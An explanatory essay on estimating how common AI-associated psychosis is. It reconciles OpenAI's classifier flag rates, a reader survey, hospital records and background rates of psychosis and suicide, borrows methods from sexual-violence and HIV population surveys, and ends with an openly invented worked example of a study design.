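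Measured on the same basis, the hospital's figure is about a third of what the reader survey predicts, though the calculation is rough. More people receive treatment at some point over three years than in any single year, and if the share were 40%, the prediction would fall from 85 to about 46. Either shortfall is easy to believe because clinicians seldom record chatbot use. The match between 1 in 7,700 and 1 in 8,000 is a coincidence, and the two figures would not have matched if Vanderbilt had divided its 28 cases by the number of patients with psychosis.

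### From a week to a year

OpenAI's 0.07% covers a single week. If the same people show signs every week, the share over a year is also 0.07%. If entirely different people show signs each week, the yearly share is 52 times as high, or about 3.6%.

Which is closer depends on how long an episode lasts. Suppose the weekly share is steady and OpenAI flags each affected user in every week of one episode. With episodes of 13 weeks, a thirteenth of the people flagged in any week are new. The year's total is the first week's share plus the new cases from the other 51 weeks:

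share over a year = weekly share × (1 + 51 / episode length in weeks)

| Episode length | Share of users over a year |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.6% |
| 4 weeks | 0.96% |
| 13 weeks | 0.34% |
| 26 weeks | 0.21% |
| 1 year | 0.14% |
| Permanent | 0.07% |

Nobody has measured how long AI-associated psychosis lasts, so we have to estimate its length from other conditions. *Longitudinal Course of Bipolar I Disorder* (Solomon and colleagues, 2010) followed patients with that disorder and found that half of their mood episodes ended within 13 weeks. Ordinary psychotic disorders last much longer. *Psychotic Disorder*, a chapter of England's national mental health survey by Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues, cites a review in which the median prevalence was 3.89 per 1,000 people at a given moment and 4.30 per 1,000 over 12 months. Because those figures are so close, the formula gives an average length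 of about nine years. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so nine years is only a rough indication, but it suggests that most people who are psychotic at a given moment were also psychotic months earlier.

Assuming that episodes last at least four weeks on average narrows the range from 0.07–3.6% to 0.07–1%. An average of 13 weeks gives 0.34%, a reasonable middle value if manic episodes are a fair guide. These figures assume that the flags are correct. False flags add up differently over a year, because someone flagged by mistake, such as a novelist who writes one alarming scene, may never be flagged again. In the pessimistic scenario for OpenAI's classifier, 0.008% of users are true cases in a given week and 0.062% are mistakes. Over a year of 13-week episodes, the true cases grow to about 0.04%, while the mistakes grow to 3.2% if they fall on new people every week. The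 share of flagged users who are true cases would then drop from one in nine to about one in 80. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many different accounts it flags in a year and how many of those it flags in more than one week.

The middle value also looks far too high compared with the reader survey. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), so 0.34% of users would be around 1 in 590 adults, nearly 14 times the reader survey's rate. False flags or friends who never noticed could explain the gap. But the two figures would differ even if both were accurate, because OpenAI counts anyone who shows signs of psychosis while using ChatGPT, including people who have had schizophrenia for 20 years and whose friends wouldn't blame a chatbot.

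### Background rates

A large share of the users OpenAI flagged may have psychosis that chatbots did not cause. If psychosis is as common among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as in the studies that Brown and colleagues cite, about 3.1 million of them are psychotic at any given moment. OpenAI flagged 560,000. Even if every flag was correct, that is less than a fifth of the number expected if chatbots had no effect.

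The total is probably low because most people with psychosis ask ChatGPT about ordinary things, such as recipes and homework, and never type anything that would reveal a delusion. They might also use ChatGPT less than others do, though Buck and Maheux found that young adults with many psychosis-like symptoms were about as likely as anyone else to have used generative AI. The low total is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT is harmless.

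The background rate of psychosis is uncertain. Brown and colleagues put psychotic disorder at 0.4% of English adults over the past year, or 0.5% when they combined three surveys. RTI International's *New study finds at least twice as many US adults experience schizophrenia* reports that 1.8% of Americans aged 18 to 65 have ever had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder, and The Hospitalist gives the same study's past-year figure as 1.2%. The American study included prisons, homeless shelters and psychiatric hospitals, while the English survey covered only private households. Even after decades of work on how to count psychosis, the two countries' past-year estimates differ by a factor of two or three.

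The English survey also shows that asking people directly would miss most cases of psychotic disorder. Only 37.1% of the people whom clinical interviewers identified as having had such a disorder in the past year thought they had ever had one.

For suicidal thoughts and behaviour, recent national surveys agree better. The figures are for the past year.

| Population | Suicidal thoughts | Made a plan | Attempted suicide |
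|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2025 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| US 12- to 17-year-olds, 2025 | 10.3% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| England, ages 16–74, 2023/4 | 6.7% | | 1.0% |
| France, ages 18–79, 2024 | 5.2% | | 0.4% |

The American figures come from SAMHSA, the English ones from Butt, Randall and colleagues' *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, and the French ones from Santé publique France's *Suicidal Behavior in France*. The questions differ somewhat. SAMHSA counts "serious" thoughts, whereas the English interviewers asked about thoughts of taking one's life "even though you would not actually do it". The English rates also come from face-to-face interviews, and Butt and colleagues note that people generally report more when they can type their answers into a laptop.

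OpenAI flagged 0.15% of weekly users for signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each crisis lasted a week, that would come to 7.8% of users over a year, more than four times the share of American adults who make a suicide plan each year. If crises last about five weeks, the yearly total is 1.7%, almost exactly the American figure. But for the flagged users to be just the people who would have been planning suicide anyway, nearly all of them would have to tell ChatGPT about it every week, which is hard to believe. So either many flags are false or cover more than planning, or suicidal people are over-represented among ChatGPT's users. They may be over-represented because distressed people look for someone to talk to late at night, or because the chatbot makes some of them worse, but the rate alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

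### How many cases would be chatbot users anyway

About 2.5 million American adults under 66 met the criteria for a schizophrenia spectrum disorder in the past year. If they use chatbots as much as other adults do, Pew Research Center's figures imply that about 1.2 million of them use one and 600,000 use one every day. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. At that rate, about 250,000 of the adults with these disorders would do so too, and reporters could find many people with psychosis who confide in a chatbot even if chatbots had harmed none of them.

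Evidence of harm would have to come from an excess over these numbers. Suppose a hospital asks 100 patients with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use before they fell ill, and finds that 35 had used one daily, compared with 24% of adults. The other 65 patients came from the 76% of adults who don't use one daily. If daily users fell ill at the same rate as those adults, they would account for 20 or 21 patients. The excess is 14 or 15 patients, about 40% of the daily users in the group.

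An excess of that size would not prove that chatbots had harmed anyone. Young people use chatbots more and are also more likely to have a first psychotic episode, so the comparison group would have to match the patients' ages. People may also turn to chatbots as psychosis is developing. In Buck and Maheux's survey, the odds of using chatbots several times a day were 2.56 times as high for young users at elevated risk of psychosis as for the others. Pew estimates that 16% of all adults use chatbots that often, and multiplying the odds by 2.56 gives about 33%. If early symptoms lead to heavy use, about a third of a hospital's new patients would be heavy users even if chatbots did no harm, and only a share well above that would be suspicious. But the 33% would already include the harm if heavy use produced the symptoms. The only good way to tell which came first is to survey the same people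 repeatedly, starting before any of them is ill.

One could also look for a rise in psychosis as a whole. Jongsma and colleagues (2019), in *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17*, put the number of new cases at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. The reader survey's strictest definition implies roughly 1 per 100,000. Its looser definition, which excludes only people with an earlier psychotic illness and people with merely strange ideas, implies almost 5. Suppose that none of these cases would have occurred otherwise. A psychiatric service covering 500,000 people would normally see about 135 new patients a year, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 12 either way. Under the strict definition it would see six more, which nobody would notice. Under the looser one it would see 24 more, which an attentive department might notice. John Torous told the Harvard Gazette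 that he never saw the wave of patients he expected, which is compatible with the strict rate and probably with the looser one.

NatCen, a British research organisation, describes the prevalence of psychotic disorder in England as stable, but this is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. Interviewers for NHS England's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey* questioned 6,912 people between March 2023 and July 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots than now. Clinical interviews confirmed 16 cases, and the 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0.2% to 0.7%, so psychosis could have risen by half without the survey detecting it.

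### Rival surveys of sexual violence

Criminologists found a similar mismatch between estimates of how many American women are raped. For 2010, the CDC's National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey estimated that about 1.3 million women had experienced a rape or attempted rape in the past 12 months. The National Crime Victimization Survey estimated about 188,000 rapes and sexual assaults that year, even though its figure also included men and teenagers.

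The crime survey is introduced to respondents as a survey about crime and asks fairly general questions about unwanted sexual activity, while the CDC's is introduced as a health survey and describes specific acts. Someone assaulted by a boyfriend may not think of it as a crime, so the framing alone can change the answer. But the CDC's survey also had a much lower response rate and no earlier interview to control telescoping, either of which could have made its estimate too high.

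Bonnie Fisher, Francis Cullen and Michael Turner had already tested how much the questions matter, in *The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (2000). They surveyed two similar national samples of about 4,400 college women each over the same period. One sample heard detailed descriptions of particular acts, and the other heard questions modelled on the crime survey's. In the first sample, 2.8% reported a completed or attempted rape since the start of the academic year, compared with about 0.3% in the second. Interviewers followed up each yes with detailed questions about the incident, so the higher figure didn't come from counting every yes to a vague question.

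They also asked the women in the first group whether they considered what had happened to be rape. Slightly under half of those whose accounts met the definition of a completed rape said yes. A survey that uses the word "rape" will miss many of the others, much as a survey about psychosis will miss most people who have it.

The National Research Council's 2014 report *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* concluded that the crime survey was probably undercounting, and recommended a separate survey with its own questions and more privacy. It did not average the rival figures. In the dispute over defensive gun use, by contrast, the larger figure was hard to reconcile with outside records, so the survey with the higher rate is not always right. An experiment that varied the questions and held nearly everything else constant settled more of the argument about rape. Nobody has done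 this for chatbots, though it would be cheap. Researchers could ask half of a sample "Have you experienced AI psychosis?" and give the other half a description of what it is like.

### Multipliers and pooled estimates

HIV programmes need to know how many sex workers or drug injectors live in a city in order to plan clinics and order supplies, so they can't wait for a perfect survey. They often use a multiplier method. Suppose outreach workers hand out 500 distinctive key rings to sex workers, one each. Some weeks later, a separate survey of sex workers finds that 10% received one. Then

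estimated total = number who received the object / share of the survey who received it

which is 500 / 0.10 = 5,000. The number can also come from a clinic's records, as it did in Curitiba. The method is capture-recapture with a survey in place of the second list, and nobody has to match names. It fails if people lie about the key ring or pass it on, or if the survey mostly reaches the same people as the outreach workers. If the survey's recruiters stood outside the same bars, 25% might have a key ring, and the estimate would fall to 2,000.

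In principle, the almost 450 accounts at the Human Line Project could serve as the first number. If one person in a survey of 100 affected people had submitted an account, the estimated total would be 45,000, but the interval around that total would run from about 8,000 to nearly two million. A multiplier works only if the first source reached a decent share of the group, and both numbers have to cover the same countries and use the same case definition.

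Programmes usually try several methods and get different estimates. *Estimates of the size of key populations at risk for HIV infection* (Okal and colleagues, 2013) took the median of the results for Nairobi as its best estimate and the lowest and highest as plausible limits. For female sex workers, the median was about 29,000, with limits of 10,000 and 54,000.

Pooling biased estimates gives a biased estimate with a narrower interval. Suppose three surveys each find only half of all cases, and each has a standard error of 20%. Pooling them cuts the standard error to about 12%, and the interval runs from 39% to 61% of the true figure, which makes the wrong answer look more certain. Standard pooling also gives the most weight to the figure with the smallest sampling error. If OpenAI's 0.07% reflects 560,000 flagged users, the reader survey's 77 cases and Vanderbilt's 28 would together get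 about 0.02% of the weight. The pooled estimate for chatbots would be almost identical to OpenAI's, including its unknown number of false flags.

People who pool the estimates anyway reply that a health department has to budget for some number, and that picking one favourite study hides the disagreement completely. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A median is also less sensitive than a weighted average to one huge dataset, and limits as wide as Nairobi's don't give much false confidence. These are good arguments when the methods fail for different reasons.

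For AI-associated psychosis, some of the estimates probably fail for the same reason. CIP found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional thinking were also more likely to hide how much they used AI from family and therapists (a correlation of 0.42). Friends and clinicians would then miss the same people, and averaging their reports would not correct the omission. Brown and colleagues say that even ordinary studies of psychosis are hard to pool because their methods vary so much. They did combine three rounds of the English survey, which raised the number of confirmed cases from 16 to 65. This was sensible because the rounds asked nearly the same questions. It reduced chance error but could not correct for leaving out people in hospitals and prisons, as all three rounds did.

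### A checking procedure

A study designed to make the sources comparable would use one case definition throughout. Without one, estimates can vary widely, as reviews of chatbot use show. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites estimates ranging from 3% to 70% for the share of AI users who turn to it for their mental health. For AI-associated psychosis, a workable definition might be a false belief that, in the past 12 months, lasted at least a week despite clear evidence against it, grew during conversations with a chatbot, and disrupted the person's work, relationships or safety. Because this definition doesn't include cause, a clinician can apply it without guessing what would have happened without the chatbot.

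Researchers would then ask a random sample of adults about themselves and, separately, about their acquaintances. Surveys on suicide already do something similar. AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency, reports both on people's own suicidal thoughts and behaviour and on suicides and attempts among those close to them. In the year before the survey, 4.7% of respondents had someone close to them die by suicide or attempt it. If Australians attempt suicide about as often as the French or the English, the "know someone" formula implies that each respondent was in effect reporting on five to 12 people.

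That circle of 12 people is far smaller than the 150 in the reader survey, partly because the two surveys define closeness differently and partly because many suicide attempts stay secret. If the reader survey's respondents also had useful knowledge of only 12 people each, the rate of AI-associated psychosis would be about 1 in 650. The true rate is probably well below that, because a week of loud delusions is harder to hide than an overdose. Asking both kinds of question in one survey would make it possible to measure the difference instead of guessing.

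Some respondents who use chatbots would agree to let researchers read their logs. The researchers would run the same classifier on every log and record how often it flags people who turn out to be well.

Clinicians would examine samples of both the people who said yes and those who said no. The English survey shows that this is practical but can go wrong. Its screening questions picked out 678 people, of whom 276 went on to a clinical interview. The rest refused, could not be reached or dropped out, and weighting can correct for that only if they resemble the people who took part. Brown and colleagues also treated everyone who screened negative as healthy, even when a clinical interview later suggested psychosis. That assumption would be unwise for a new condition with an untested screen. Among the people who said no, researchers would sample most heavily from those with warning signs, such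 as a flagged log. Interviewers would have to get help for anyone they found in danger, and participants should know this before they agree to take part.

Before looking at the results, the researchers would write down what each source should show if another source's estimate is right. They would also fix the values for visibility, false reports and the share of cases that clinicians record. Otherwise they could too easily adjust those values afterwards until the estimates agree.

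### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers screen 40,000 adults, fewer than the 60,000 or so people who answer SAMHSA's survey each year. Eight hundred answer yes to a question describing the experience. Clinicians examine half of them and confirm 12 cases, which implies 24 among the 800. Another 1,200 answer no but have warning signs. Clinicians examine half of those and confirm four cases, which implies eight more. The estimated total is 32 cases, or 1 in 1,250 adults, with a standard error of about a quarter of the estimate.

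Clinicians also examine 1,000 of the remaining 38,000 people and find no cases. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, so this group could contain as many as 114 cases, and the overall rate could be as high as 1 in 270.

A random 4,000 of the respondents also report on their acquaintances, 300 each, and describe 180 cases. The researchers had decided beforehand to assume that half of such reports are true, that affected people know 70% as many people as others do, and that 40% of their contacts know about the trouble. These assumptions give a rate of 1 in 3,700, a third of the rate from the clinical interviews.

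The researchers use two other sources to check which estimate is closer. The first is a year of logs shared by 5,000 chatbot users. The classifier detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Half of all adults use chatbots and all cases are among users, so the rate among users is double the rate among adults. The second source is a search of clinical notes by the hospitals in a region of a million adults. The researchers assume that 60% of affected people reach care and that clinicians mention the chatbot in the notes of 20% of those who do.

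| Source | Expected if 1 in 270 | Expected if 1 in 1,250 | Expected if 1 in 3,700 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported among acquaintances | 2,450 | 540 | 180 | 180 |
| Users flagged in the logs | 34 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Patients in hospital notes | 440 | 96 | 32 | 90 |

The acquaintance reports necessarily match the last rate because the researchers calculated it from them. None of the sources gives a rate close to 1 in 270, so there are probably few hidden cases among the people who said no and had no warning signs. The hospital notes fit 1 in 1,250. The logs also favor that rate, but only slightly, because a classifier expected to flag seven people will flag 12 or more about one time in 20 by chance.

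The acquaintance survey's estimate is now the only one that disagrees with the others. It would match the clinical interviews if only about 13% of an affected person's contacts knew, instead of 40%. The researchers can test that by asking people with confirmed cases who knew at the time. The clinicians confirmed only 16 cases, which is too few, so the researchers would have to recruit more people through hospitals and relatives. A result close to 13% would resolve the disagreement, but 40% would mean it has some other cause.

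The assumption about hospital notes would then be the most likely source of the error. If clinicians mention the chatbot in the notes of 60% of affected patients rather than 20%, the same 90 patients imply only 250 cases in the region, or 1 in 4,000, which agrees with the estimate from acquaintances. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt investigators, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should start assessing how much patients use AI and check in about it regularly. The randomised comparison between clinics would show how much clinicians now leave out.
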